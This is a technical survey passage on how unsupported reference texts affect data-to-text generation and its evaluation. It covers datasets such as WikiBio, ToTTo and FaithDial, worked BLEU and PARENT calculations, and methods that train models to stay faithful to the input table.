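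Because the rule applies to runs of sentences, some unsupported statements can remain. The report on the Rockets says Howard "was supposed to be limited to 24 minutes" but played 30 and scored 26 points. The sentence meets the condition for staying because the tables contain the 30 minutes and the 26 points, but they do not contain the planned limit.

Filtering for support also does not fix other faults in the original collection. *Learning to Select, Track, and Generate for Data-to-Text* (2019) states that some RotoWire games have two reports, which are sometimes split between the training data and the validation or test data.

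Parikh and colleagues had people edit the texts for ToTTo. A program first looked for Wikipedia tables and sentences that seemed to belong together, for example because the same unusual number appeared in both. Infoboxes were excluded to avoid overlap with WikiBio. Annotators then took each pair through several steps:

1. They highlighted the table cells that supported the sentence, and dropped the pair if there were none. About 70% of the pairs survived.
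2. They deleted every phrase that the table did not support. This changed 85% of the sentences and cut their average length from 26.6 tokens to 15.9.
3. They replaced a pronoun or other unclear phrase with a name, so that the sentence made sense on its own.
4. A second group of annotators corrected the grammar, changing 27% of the sentences.

In one original sentence, the German sprinter Gabriele Becker was selected to run at the 1995 World Championships "after winning the German under-23 100 m title". The table lists her results at the championships but not the earlier title. The final version is "Gabriele Becker competed at the 1995 World Championships both individually and in the relay."

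This procedure produced about 121,000 training items, but it took a great deal of human work and removed much of what Wikipedia's editors had written. When raters later checked a sample of the finished references, they judged 93.6% to be faithful. However, they accepted support from another annotator's reference as well as from the table, so the share that the table alone supports could be lower. In a separate sample of 100 sentences, 12% required background information.

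Whether a ToTTo reference is supported also depends on how much of the source a system receives. Of the same 100 sentences, 82% relied on the title of the Wikipedia page, so many references become divergent again if the system receives only the highlighted cells. *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (2024) also describes ToTTo's inputs as often problematic and cites earlier work that found relevant cells that were not highlighted.

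Deleting phrases works less well in a conversation, where each reply has to make sense after the one before it. For *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) therefore had ten trained crowdworkers rewrite replies from Wizard of Wikipedia. If the source passage did not support a reply, the workers replaced the unsupported content with information from the passage, in their own words. When the passage could not answer the seeker's question, the wizard had to admit not knowing and offer something relevant instead. The workers also rewrote vague and unhelpful replies, and adjusted the seeker's next message if it no longer fit.

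FaithDial changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies and 28.1% of the seeker's messages. Its own check of the original conversations found unsupported content in 71.4% of replies, between the two earlier estimates. Annotators spent six minutes on each task and earned about $17 to $18 an hour, and a linguistics student reviewed samples of their work every day. Because money was limited, the researchers covered only part of the original training data, so FaithDial's training set is about a third the size of Wizard of Wikipedia's.

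The wizard also changed from a person who could talk about hobbies to a bot. In the new reply in the surfing conversation, the wizard says it cannot surf because it is "just your virtual bot", then describes what surfers do. The passage about surfing does not support the remark about being a bot either, but the new dataset's rules allow it.

Three new workers checked 500 of the rewritten replies and, by majority vote, still found unsupported content in 5.6%.

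### Doing without references

Newer work sometimes avoids the problem by leaving references out of the evaluation. Song and colleagues tested systems on data from five areas, including weather forecasts, ice hockey games and mobile phones, with 100 test inputs in each and no reference texts. Two language models checked each output against its data for errors, and people reviewed a sample of the models' judgments.

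References remained useful for training. Song and colleagues chose WebNLG because people had written its texts to match the facts. They also tried KELM-Q1, a filtered collection from 2025 that draws on Wikidata and Wikipedia, though they expected its references to be noisy because a program had constructed them. In most of the five areas, KELM-Q1 led to more errors and poorer coverage of the data than WebNLG did.

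## Scoring by overlap with a divergent reference, and the PARENT correction

Scoring against references is still common. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 text generation papers from four major conferences between 2020 and 2025. BLEU and ROUGE remained primary measures throughout, even though 46% of the 2025 papers used a language model to judge outputs.

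When the reference contains unsupported claims, overlap scores can rank a false output above a true one. Dhingra and colleagues showed this with three made-up descriptions of Michael Dahlquist. They proposed a measure, PARENT, that compares an output with the infobox as well as the reference.

### How a false biography gets the best BLEU score

All three descriptions start like the reference, with Dahlquist's name and dates and the words "was a drummer". The reference then continues "in the Seattle band Silkworm", while the descriptions end as follows:

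| Output | Ending after "drummer" | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grateful Dead | "in the California band Grateful Dead." | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Short | None | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Seattle | "from Seattle, Washington." | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

The Grateful Dead output is false. The other two are fully supported, and the Seattle output is the more informative of them. PARENT ranks the Seattle output first and the false one last, but the false output has the highest BLEU score and the Seattle output has the lowest ROUGE score.

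The BLEU scores can be checked by hand. For a single sentence,

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams (sequences of n tokens) that also occur in the reference. An n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. B is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the output. The reference has 22 tokens, including punctuation.

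| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grateful Dead | 20/23 | 17/22 | 16/21 | 15/20 | 1 |
| Short | 17/17 | 15/16 | 14/15 | 13/14 | 0.75 |
| Seattle | 18/21 | 15/20 | 14/19 | 13/18 | 0.95 |

The reference and the Grateful Dead output both name a band, so they share "in", "the" and "band", as well as longer sequences such as "was a drummer in". The only single tokens that don't match are "California", "Grateful" and "Dead". The output is also long enough to avoid the length penalty.

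Nearly everything in the short output matches, but the penalty cuts its score by a quarter because it has only 17 tokens. In the Seattle output, "from" and "Washington" do not match, and neither does the third comma, because the reference has only two. "Seattle" matches only by accident, because the reference mentions it as the band's home city, and none of the longer sequences after "drummer" match.

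### Estimating what the infobox supports

PARENT (Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table) starts from an entailment probability, w(g), which estimates how likely an n-gram g is to be correct given the table. Dhingra and colleagues tried two simple ways of calculating w(g).

The word-overlap version, PARENT-W, takes the share of the tokens in g that occur anywhere in the table, in field names or in values:

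w(g) = (number of tokens of g that occur in the table) / n

For Dahlquist's infobox, this gives:

| n-gram | Tokens found in the infobox | w(g) |
|---|---|---|
| Silkworm | None | 0 |
| Seattle | Seattle | 1 |
| the Seattle band | Seattle | 1/3 |
| drummer from Seattle | drummer, Seattle | 2/3 |
| Seattle , Washington | All three | 1 |
| drummer from Skokie | drummer, Skokie | 2/3 |

The last row shows how crude this is, because "drummer from Skokie" gets the same value as "drummer from Seattle" even though Skokie is only where Dahlquist died.

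The co-occurrence version, PARENT-C, uses the training data to estimate how strongly each word in a table predicts a given word in the reference. For each token of g, it takes the highest of these probabilities over all the words in the table, and then the geometric mean over the tokens:

w(g) = (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose "drummer" has a probability of 0.9 given this infobox, and "band" has 0.4 because many references for drummers mention a band. Then w("drummer band") is √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6, compared with 0.5 by word overlap.

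This version can count "linguistics" in a table as support for "linguist" in a text, which exact matching cannot. But it learns from references that themselves diverge from their tables. If references for drummers often mention a band that their tables do not, the estimate treats "band" as partly supported for every drummer.

### From entailment to a score

PARENT's precision gives an n-gram full credit if it matches the reference, and w(g) if it does not. Let c(g) be the number of times g occurs in the output, and m(g) the number of those occurrences that the reference can match. For n-grams of length n,

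Eₚⁿ = Σ [m(g) + (c(g) − m(g)) × w(g)] / Σ c(g)

In the Seattle output, 14 of the 19 three-token sequences match the reference. The other five get partial or full credit from the infobox:

- "a drummer from" gets 1/3.
- "drummer from Seattle", "from Seattle ," and ", Washington ." get 2/3 each.
- "Seattle , Washington" gets 1.

The total rises from 14 to 17⅓, so the precision for this length is 0.91 instead of 0.74. The total for the Grateful Dead output does not change, because its five unmatched three-token sequences contain no words from the infobox. The overall precision, Eₚ, is the geometric mean of the precisions for lengths one to four, as in BLEU.

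Recall against the reference uses w(g) as a weight, with r(g) for the number of times g occurs in the reference:

Eᵣⁿ(R) = Σ m(g) × w(g) / Σ r(g) × w(g)

With word overlap, "band" and "Silkworm" have zero weight, so omitting them doesn't lower single-token recall. Of the reference's 22 tokens, 12 also occur in the infobox. The short output contains all of these except "Seattle", so its single-token recall is 11/12. Without weights, it would be 17/22. Omitting unsupported words can still lower recall slightly for longer sequences, because a sequence such as "the Seattle band" keeps a weight of 1/3 for its one supported word.

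PARENT also measures recall against the table, so that outputs get credit for including facts the reference omits. If the table has K values, v₁ to v_K, then

Eᵣ(T) = (1/K) × Σ LCS(vₖ, output) / |vₖ|

LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the largest number of tokens that occur in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. |vₖ| is the number of tokens in the value. For the birthplace "Seattle , Washington", the Seattle output gets 3/3. The other two get 1/3 because they match only the comma. Order also matters, so an output with "December 22 , 1965" gets only 2/3 if the table stores the date as "22 December 1965".

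A weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each kind of recall counts:

Eᵣ = Eᵣ(R)^(1−λ) × Eᵣ(T)^λ

The combined recall is high only if both parts are reasonably high. With equal weights, recalls of 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.3, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. This keeps scores low for systems that list table values without turning them into sentences. Researchers with human ratings can choose the weight λ that best fits those ratings. Otherwise, Dhingra and colleagues set 1 − λ to the reference's own recall against the table, so a reference that covers little of its table counts for less. On WikiBio, λ averages 0.6.

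The score for one item is 2EₚEᵣ / (Eₚ + Eᵣ), and a system's score is the average over all items. If an item has several references, PARENT uses whichever gives the highest score. For ToTTo, where annotators had highlighted the relevant cells, Parikh and colleagues calculated recall against those cells instead of the whole table.

The complete calculation for Dahlquist, with word overlap and the plain-text version of his infobox that Dhingra and colleagues print, comes out as follows:

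| Output | Precision | Recall against reference | Recall against infobox | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grateful Dead | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Short | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Seattle | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.81 |

The published scores are about 0.03 higher, probably because of details such as the date format, but the order is the same. The Grateful Dead output still has the highest recall against the reference but comes last because of its low precision. The Seattle output overtakes the short one because it recovers more of the infobox.

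### Comparing extracted facts

Wiseman and colleagues had earlier proposed comparing facts instead of words. Their program finds a name and a number in the same sentence of a basketball report, such as "Miami Heat" and "95", and predicts how they are related, if at all. In this case the number is the team's points. The program produces a list of records in the same form as the game's tables.

The program learns from reports and tables without any hand-made labels. If the table lists 95 points for Miami, "points" becomes the correct label for the pair of Miami and 95. When the table allows several labels, training accepts any of them. Thabo Sefolosha had five assists and five rebounds in one game, so either label is accepted for his "5". On new data, over 90% of the relations the program extracted were correct, but it found only about 60% of those it should have found.

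Wiseman and colleagues computed three measures from the extracted records. Relation generation is the share of the output's records that appear in the table, reported with their number. Content selection compares the output's records with those extracted from the reference, and content ordering compares the order in which the two texts present them. These measures showed that neural systems with good word-overlap scores were poor at choosing what to report.

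Relation generation doesn't use the reference at scoring time, so unsupported statements in the reference cannot directly affect the score. However, it only covers the kinds of fact that the tables contain. If a system invents a knee injury, the score stays the same because the program has no record type for injuries.

The program also relies on every table having the same fields, which is not true of WikiBio. Dhingra and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to read a biography and write the infobox, the reverse of the usual task. Because WikiBio references omit so much of the infobox, the network often had to produce entries that were not in the biography, and it learned to make some up. Only 42.8% of the entries it extracted exactly matched the real infobox, and it recovered 31.0% of the real entries. Dhingra and colleagues added RG-F, a variant of relation generation that combines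 precision with recall against the table.

### Testing the measures against human preferences

To compare these measures, Dhingra and colleagues built 16 systems. One filled in templates, and another was a basic neural network. A third added attention, which lets a network focus on different parts of the table as it generates text. The other 13 were versions of a pointer-generator network, which can also copy words from the table. They differed only in how they searched for the best sentence, for example in how strongly they favored longer ones.

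The researchers collected eight comparisons for each of 1,100 tables from WikiBio's validation data, or 8,800 in total. About 500 crowdworkers took part, and one worker judged each pair. The worker saw a table and two sentences, either from two systems or from a system and the reference, and chose the better summary based on naturalness, faithfulness to the table and how well the sentence captured the most important information. The researchers told workers to count any added information against a sentence, even if it was true and valuable.

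A statistical procedure called Thurstone's method turned these choices into one score per system, based on how often workers preferred it to its rivals:

| Source of the sentences | Human score |
|---|---|
| Pointer-generator network | 0.40 |
| References | 0.20 |
| Neural network with attention | −0.12 |
| Templates | −0.19 |
| Basic neural network | −0.28 |

Only the differences between scores are meaningful. On the method's usual scale, a gap of 0.20 would mean that workers prefer the pointer-generator's sentence to the human one about 58% of the time. By the standard of this task, the texts that BLEU and ROUGE treat as ideal were therefore worse than the best system's output. This doesn't show that the system writes better biographies than Wikipedia's editors, because the editors were not trying to describe an infobox, and 62% of their sentences contained extra information that workers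 had to penalize.

The researchers then correlated each measure's scores with the human scores. They did this once for four systems, one from each family, and once for the 13 versions of the pointer-generator network. The results table includes METEOR, another reference-based measure, and BLEU-T, a version of BLEU that uses the input table's values as additional references.

| Measure | Text or data compared with the output | Four families | 13 settings of one model |
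|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | Reference | 0.518 | −0.585 |
| METEOR | Reference | 0.697 | −0.079 |
| BLEU | Reference | 0.548 | 0.407 |
| Content selection | Reference | 0.735 | −0.604 |
| BLEU-T | Reference and table | 0.688 | 0.587 |
| RG-F | Table | 0.753 | 0.763 |
| PARENT-C | Reference and table | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| PARENT-W | Reference and table | 0.912 | 0.763 |

ROUGE still separated good families from bad ones to some extent, because garbled sentences match few references. Its correlation was negative for the 13 settings, which all produced fluent text and differed mainly in how much information they included and how accurate it was. A researcher who used ROUGE to choose among them would therefore have tended to pick a worse one. Content selection had the same problem even though it compares facts, because it also treats the reference as the standard.

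RG-F did about as well as PARENT on the 13 settings, despite its unreliable extraction program. One reason may be that the program's mistakes affected all the systems similarly and largely canceled out over 1,100 tables. RG-F may also have had an advantage because four of the 13 settings used the same program to choose among their candidate sentences. PARENT-W was significantly better than RG-F only in the comparison of families, but it is much easier to use because it needs no training.

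Dhingra and colleagues also chose a single λ to maximize correlation with the human scores, which raised PARENT-W's correlations to 0.982 and 0.844. These figures are probably optimistic because the researchers tested λ on the same scores they used to choose it.

### What makes the difference

PARENT-W's average over the two comparisons was 0.838. The average fell to 0.168 when the researchers removed the entailment probability, so that unmatched n-grams got no credit and everything in the reference had equal weight. It fell to 0.328 when they kept the entailment probability but dropped recall against the table. Both are below BLEU's average of 0.478, so PARENT needs both corrections.

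BLEU's weakness came partly from what the references omit, as well as from their unsupported statements. Dhingra and colleagues drew samples with different proportions of fully supported references and recalculated the correlations. Those for PARENT and RG-F remained stable. For the 13 settings, BLEU's correlation was lowest when every reference was fully supported. Those references omit so much that BLEU penalized systems for including facts that workers liked. Removing divergent references from a test set could therefore make BLEU a worse guide to quality.

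WebNLG provided a control, because people had written its references to match the data. The comparison used existing human ratings of nine systems on 223 inputs. PARENT-C had a correlation of 0.877 with ratings of agreement with the meaning of the data, against 0.775 for BLEU. BLEU was slightly ahead on grammar (0.858 against 0.851) and fluency (0.811 against 0.809). Averaged over all three, PARENT-C led by 0.846 to 0.815, a much smaller gap than on WikiBio, as one would expect if divergent and incomplete references cause most of BLEU's problems.

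### How far the result can be trusted

A correlation based on four systems is unreliable. If the four were a random sample of possible systems, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, and PARENT-W's is 0.912. The threshold for 13 systems is about 0.55, but 13 versions of one network are hardly independent. The researchers estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the 1,100 tables, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of tables but not how much it depends on the choice of systems.

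PARENT is also unreliable for comparing individual sentences. Dhingra and colleagues checked how often each measure gave the higher score to the sentence a worker preferred from a pair. PARENT-C matched the worker's choice 60.6% of the time, PARENT-W 59.8% and BLEU 55.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the disagreement must come from the workers, since many pairs were close and only one person judged each. Still, a measure with agreement this low on single pairs is useful only for averages over many items.

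PARENT did less well in an independent test. *Data-QuestEval* (Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues, 2021) used human ratings of how well 200 WikiBio examples from three systems represented the data. PARENT's correlation with these ratings was 0.095 and BLEU's was 0.081, and neither was significantly different from zero. The paper's own measure, which uses automatically generated questions to compare the text with the table, reached only 0.182. On WebNLG, PARENT's correlation was 0.640 and BLEU's was 0.514. These correlations appear to be for individual texts rather than whole systems, so they don't contradict the 2019 result, but they do confirm that PARENT is a poor measure of how well a single WikiBio sentence represents the data.

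Word overlap also handles paraphrase poorly. If the table has only "linguistics", an output can still get credit for "linguist" when the reference uses that word, but an output that calls the person "a scholar of language" gets no credit from either text.

Garneau and Lamontagne (2021), in *Trainable Ranking Models to Evaluate the Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Neural Generator*, compared word matching with a trained neural model on French court records, where descriptions seldom repeat the table's wording. They used human-written descriptions as search queries and checked whether the right table entries ranked highest. A search engine that matches words scored 0.588 out of 1, and the neural model scored 0.831. For a description of someone who had pleaded guilty to possessing cannabis, word matching ranked the relevant legal provision, headed "Possession of substance", 27th, while the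 neural model ranked it first. WikiBio's tables share more wording with their references, so word matching probably misses less there.

### When a model remembers the reference

PARENT gives full credit for any n-gram that matches the reference, including one the table doesn't support. Dhingra and colleagues justified this in a footnote by arguing that a system is unlikely to produce the same extra words as the reference. Their example was "Silkworm", the name of Dahlquist's band, which a system would almost never write. This was reasonable for their own systems, which were trained on WikiBio and had no other source of information about the band. Even for those systems, it was less safe when the extra words were predictable, because a system that calls a golfer American without support from the table will often match the reference.

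A language model trained on Wikipedia may already have seen the reference. Suppose such a model is given Dahlquist's infobox, is told to use nothing else, and writes the Wikipedia sentence from memory. Every n-gram matches, so the sentence's precision and its recall against the reference are both 1. Its recall against the infobox is 0.50, the same as the short output's. By the hand calculation above, its PARENT score is 0.83, higher than the Seattle output's 0.81, even though it contains two claims that the infobox does not support and that would have counted against it under the workers' instructions.

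This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. The formula also implies that adding other memorized facts doesn't help, even if they are true. If the model adds that Dahlquist's brother formed the band Dama/Libra, the new words match neither the reference nor the table, so its precision falls. PARENT would thus score a model that has memorized a particular sentence from the reference higher than one that outputs equally true facts about the same person.

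How often this happens depends on how much of Wikipedia models remember. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many modern training collections include Wikipedia, and found that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters could recall roughly half of the Wikipedia entities it sampled. Recalling a fact doesn't mean a model can reproduce the sentence, but a single remembered name, such as "Silkworm", is enough to earn credit. *Many-Shot Regurgitation (MSR) Prompting* (2024) found a clear difference in word-for-word matches between Wikipedia articles published before and after the training cutoffs of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.

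A model can produce a matching phrase without remembering it, because some phrases are easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) examined ten-token Wikipedia passages that the model OLMo 2 appeared to have memorized and classed 24% of them as false positives. Biographies are especially formulaic, so a match on "was an American" is weak evidence of memory, while a match on an unusual band name is much stronger.

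The most direct test of whether memorization raises WikiBio scores is small and inconclusive. Iravani and Conrad (2024), in *Towards More Effective Table-to-Text Generation*, had Llama 3 and Phi-3 write biographies from WikiBio tables and for people whose Wikipedia pages were created after June 2024, when both models were already public. If memorization raised the scores, they should have been lower for the new pages. With no examples in the prompt, Phi-3's BLEU score fell from 0.470 to 0.405, but Llama 3's rose slightly, from 0.401 to 0.417. BERTScore, which compares meanings rather than exact words, fell for both models. The two sets covered different people and articles, and the new set apparently had fewer than 20 biographies, judging by the decimals in its average ratings. Iravani and Conrad did not calculate PARENT or count how often the models reproduced unsupported words.

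Memorization could also affect comparisons between models. *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (2024) used PARENT to score 12 language models on five datasets, and found that larger models in a family usually scored higher. The scores alone cannot show why. Larger models may describe data better, but if they have also memorized more of the references, part of the increase would come from the credit PARENT gives for matching them.

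### Removing the reference's advantage

One remedy is to stop giving credit for matching the reference. The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) describes PARENT-T, a variant that calculates both precision and recall against the table alone. "Silkworm" then gets no credit, whether a model guessed it, remembered it or looked it up. However, PARENT-T no longer compares outputs with a human-written sentence, which was meant to ensure that they read like proper sentences. This matters less for current language models, which rarely have trouble with grammar.

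Researchers can also change the data so that a model can't rely on memorized facts. Axelsson and Skantze (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, took sets of facts about real people and replaced the names to create fictional and counterfactual versions with the same structure. They found a significant link between ChatGPT's prior knowledge of the facts and the quality of its text. A model cannot have been trained on a Wikipedia article about an invented person, but its performance on invented people may not reflect how it performs on real ones.

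In *FreshTab*, Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025) avoided invented data by collecting tables from new Wikipedia pages every month. They included no references because nobody could write them quickly enough. Crowdworkers found no more errors in descriptions of tables from February to May 2025 than in descriptions of older tables with the same mix of topics. Memory may still have had an effect, because the models tended to make simpler statements about the new tables, which gave them fewer chances to go wrong.

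More recent measures keep PARENT's division into precision and recall but count facts instead of word sequences. Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, trained language models to label each fact in the data as correct, incorrect or omitted in the text, and to list any extra facts in the text. Precision is the number of correct facts divided by the total number of correct, incorrect and extra facts. Recall is calculated the same way, but with omitted facts counted in place of extra ones. One of their examples, a description of Marie Curie, has three correct facts, one incorrect, one omitted and two extra, so its precision is 3/6 and its recall is 3/5.

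This scheme would count a remembered "Silkworm" as extra, whether or not the reference contained it. The recall formula suits WebNLG better than WikiBio, because a WebNLG text should express every fact, while a good WikiBio sentence leaves out most of the infobox. Extra facts are also the hardest to detect, because the program has to find them in the text without a matching entry in the data. On artificial errors made from WebNLG, the best trained models reached F-scores of about 97% for omitted and incorrect facts but 82% for extra ones. GPT-5.1, prompted with instructions but not specially trained, scored 82% for omitted facts and 18% for extra ones.

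## What models learn from unsupported references

During training, a model receives an infobox and the matching Wikipedia sentence, but no indication of which words the infobox supports. It learns which details references usually contain and writes such details even when the infobox lacks them. The test references contain the same kinds of detail, so adding them can raise the model's score.

### How training rewards guessing

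Suppose that many infoboxes for cyclists omit the date of birth, but 80% of these cyclists' references continue with "(born" after the name. If q is this share and p is the probability that the model gives to "(born", the average penalty at this point in the sentence is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This treats all other continuations as a single alternative. The penalty is smallest when p = q, so training pushes the model toward a probability of 0.8. The model then has to supply a date. With no information about the month, it does best by spreading its probability evenly over all twelve, which gives a penalty of about 2.5 for that word. Giving each month a probability of only 0.001 would raise the penalty to 6.9. The model therefore learns to write a month, although the one it picks will be wrong about eleven times out of twelve.

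In an example from *Sticking to the Facts* (Tian, Narayan and colleagues, 2019), the infobox for Frank Lino contains his date and place of birth and a photo caption, "FBI surveillance photo". The reference correctly adds that he was a member of the Bonanno crime family who became an informant. A pointer-generator network trained on WikiBio falsely called him "an American criminal defense attorney". References usually give an occupation at this point, and the network produced one loosely related to the FBI.

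Kang and Hashimoto (2020) explain in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* why unsupported references have a disproportionate effect on training. The loss on a word grows without limit as the probability the model gives it approaches zero. A model that reproduced 90% of the references in exactly the right proportions but gave the other 10% a probability of zero would have infinite loss, even though an ideal judge could tell its texts from human ones only 55% of the time.

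Kang and Hashimoto also checked 300 news headlines from the Gigaword dataset by hand and found that 35% required facts missing from the accompanying text. One headline says that a Microsoft upgrade becomes available on Thursday, but the text does not mention the day. The average loss was 34.3 for headlines with new facts and 20.5 for the rest, so about a third of the headlines caused nearly half of the total loss. A model can reduce this loss by giving "Thursday" a higher probability, but it will then add days to other headlines.

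Models should generate fewer unsupported statements when their training references contain fewer of them. Consistent with this, the survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* reports that summarization models are much more faithful on CNN/Daily Mail than on XSum, where unsupported references are more of a problem.

### How the score rewards the same habit

In 2021, Rebuffel and colleagues built a model that shows the effect directly. They used their program's labels for supported and unsupported words to train three decoders, the parts of a network that generate text. The content decoder was active only for supported words, the hallucination decoder only for unsupported ones, and the fluency decoder for all words. In "Giuseppe Mariani was an Italian art director", for example, the hallucination decoder was active for "Italian", which the infobox did not support.

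When the model wrote new sentences, the researchers could set the weight of each decoder by hand. They kept the fluency decoder at 0.5 and divided the other 0.5 between the remaining two, with these results on WikiBio's validation data:

| Weight of the hallucination decoder | BLEU | PARENT precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.90 | 80.37 |
| 0.1 | 41.56 | 79.00 |
| 0.2 | 42.68 | 72.99 |
| 0.3 | 22.64 | 53.92 |

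Raising the hallucination decoder's weight from 0 to 0.2 improved BLEU by almost four points, but PARENT precision fell by more than seven. A researcher who relied on BLEU would have chosen 0.2, even though more of the text lacked support. Performance collapsed at 0.3, probably because the decoder had never learned from complete sentences.

BLEU gives higher scores to output with unsupported details partly because it penalizes short output, and leaving those details out makes sentences shorter. Rebuffel and colleagues compared two other systems that illustrate this. They trained one on references from which they had deleted the words their program flagged. It wrote "wayne r. dynes is a professor", and its sentences averaged 12.0 words across the test set. The other, an earlier network with a hierarchical design, averaged 16.8 words and placed Dynes at the University of Texas at Austin, which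 his infobox does not mention. Human raters judged 86.1% of the first system's sentences faithful and 55.0% of the hierarchical network's, but the first system had a BLEU score of 34.66 and the hierarchical network 45.14.

The references averaged 19.2 words, so BLEU's length penalty would cut the score of the shorter outputs by about 45% and that of the longer ones by about 13%. Without the penalty, the shorter outputs would score roughly 63 and the longer ones 52, reversing their order. These figures are estimates because BLEU also counts punctuation, but they suggest that the more faithful system scored lower mainly because its outputs were shorter.

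### Training models to stay with the table

Tian and colleagues tried to stop the model from learning unsupported words in the first place. Their method, confident decoding, gives each word a confidence score:

C = A + (1 − A) × P

A ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much the model draws on the infobox when it produces a word. P is the word's probability according to a separate language model that learns common sentence patterns. A word scores high if it is predictable, such as "born", or if A is high, as with an occupation copied from the infobox. A word with A = 0.3 and P = 0.01 scores only 0.31, which suggests a guess. During training, the method randomly skips words, especially those with low confidence, and the model learns from the rest. For Frank Lino, the new model gave his birth details and otherwise wrote only that he "is an American".

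Raters judged 86.8% of 500 sentences from this model faithful, up from 79.6% for the ordinary pointer-generator, while BLEU fell from 41.07 to 38.10. Skipping words in training caused the drop in BLEU, since the score was 41.29 when the researchers trained the model on complete references but kept their adjustment to its word choices.

Filippova instead kept every reference and labeled it by how noisy it was. She estimated the share of unsupported words in each training example, divided the examples by that share into five groups of equal size, and added each example's group tag to the input. To generate new sentences, she always used the tag for the cleanest group.

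One version of her estimate counted the reference words that were missing from the table. The other compared two models, only one of which was given the table. Suppose a table lists the profession "writer" but no nationality, and the reference says "is a french writer". The model with the table gives "writer" a high probability straight after "a", so it gives "french" a lower probability than the model without the table does. The method counts a word as unsupported if the model with the table fails to predict it and also gives it a lower probability than the other model does.

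The word-counting version raised the share of faithful sentences from 51% to 76%, and the two-model version raised it to 66%. Both versions lowered BLEU by between four and five points. The two-model version's sentences still covered an average of 4.5 table cells, so the gain did not come from covering less of the table. Training only on the cleanest fifth of the data worked much less well. BLEU fell to 31.9, and PARENT recall dropped from 42.0 to 37.7.

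In 2020, Rebuffel and colleagues used PARENT itself as a training signal. After ordinary training, their model wrote two sentences for each table. It chose the words of one at random according to their probabilities, and always took the most likely word for the other. The reward was the difference between their PARENT scores:

r = PARENT(random sentence) − PARENT(most likely sentence)

The training loss was −r times the log probability of the random sentence. Reducing this loss makes the random sentence more likely if it scored better than the other one, and less likely if it scored worse. The researchers weighted this loss at 0.9 and the ordinary training loss at 0.1. When they raised the first weight to 0.9987, PARENT rose significantly, but the text became much less fluent and BLEU fell to less than half that of earlier models.

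With the weight of 0.9, both BLEU and PARENT improved. The rise in PARENT is weak evidence of greater faithfulness because the model was trained to increase PARENT. Raters judged 72.6% of the model's sentences faithful, compared with 58.3% for a competing model with a higher BLEU score and 32.1% for the references. However, the raters did not evaluate the same model before the additional training, so the reward's effect on human judgments is unknown.

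The study of the three decoders has the same gap. It reports that the share of unsupported words fell from 4.20% to 1.43%, but the program that measured this had also labeled the training data.

### When faithfulness and BLEU conflict

The table below compares each method with a standard model from the same study. The PARENT scores combine precision and recall, and the last column shows the percentage of sentences that raters judged fully faithful.

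| Method | BLEU | PARENT | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident decoding (Tian and colleagues) | 41.07 → 38.10 | 52.10 → 51.38 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Confident decoding, set to write longer sentences (Tian and colleagues) | 42.50 → 44.21 | 50.94 → 54.35 | 75.6 → 80.8 |
| Tags from word counts (Filippova) | 41.0 → 36.5 | 51.8 → 51.7 | 51 → 76 |
| Tags from two models (Filippova) | 41.0 → 36.1 | 51.8 → 50.9 | 51 → 66 |
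| PARENT as reward (Rebuffel and colleagues) | 42.80 → 44.17 | 55.10 → 56.72 | Not rated → 72.6 |
| Three decoders (Rebuffel and colleagues) | 41.77 → 41.56 | 55.28 → 56.16 | Not rated → 76.6 |
| Three decoders, uncleaned ToTTo (Rebuffel and colleagues) | 21.27 → 18.35 | 29.71 → 28.25 | 20.6 → 55.9 |

In the five comparisons where both models had human ratings, faithfulness always rose, but BLEU fell in four. The combined PARENT score fell in the same four, though only very slightly in one. On WikiBio, it fell because PARENT's recall dropped while its precision rose. A researcher who looked only at the combined score would have missed improvements of up to 25 percentage points in human ratings.

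The exception is the version of confident decoding that favored longer sentences and dropped low-confidence words. It recovered more of the table, which improved BLEU, but the share of fully fluent sentences fell from 95.2% to 85.4%. Using PARENT as a reward also increased recall and BLEU. Faithfulness and BLEU can therefore improve together if a model replaces unsupported details with supported ones instead of leaving them out.

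The ToTTo result is less certain. Its models learned from the original Wikipedia sentences, which still contained the unsupported phrases that annotators later removed. Judging by the percentages, raters saw only 34 sentences from each system.

Faithfulness rates from different studies are not comparable. Tian and colleagues' raters judged an earlier network, with one of the highest BLEU scores on WikiBio, faithful in 66.4% of cases, while Filippova's raters judged it faithful in only 41%. Tian and colleagues accepted support from either the table or the reference, so their raters could approve a detail that the table didn't support if the reference contained it. The 41% also excludes sentences that Filippova's raters called "mostly faithful".

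### Ignoring the worst references

Kang and Hashimoto's solution, loss truncation, removes whole references from training. The model first trains on all the data. The program then tracks recent losses and skips examples whose loss is above a chosen cutoff, on the assumption that many of them contain unsupported facts. For Gigaword, they set the cutoff to drop 60% of the examples. Starting with all the data lets the model learn good phrasing even from headlines that are later skipped, which Filippova's model could not do because it was trained only on clean data.

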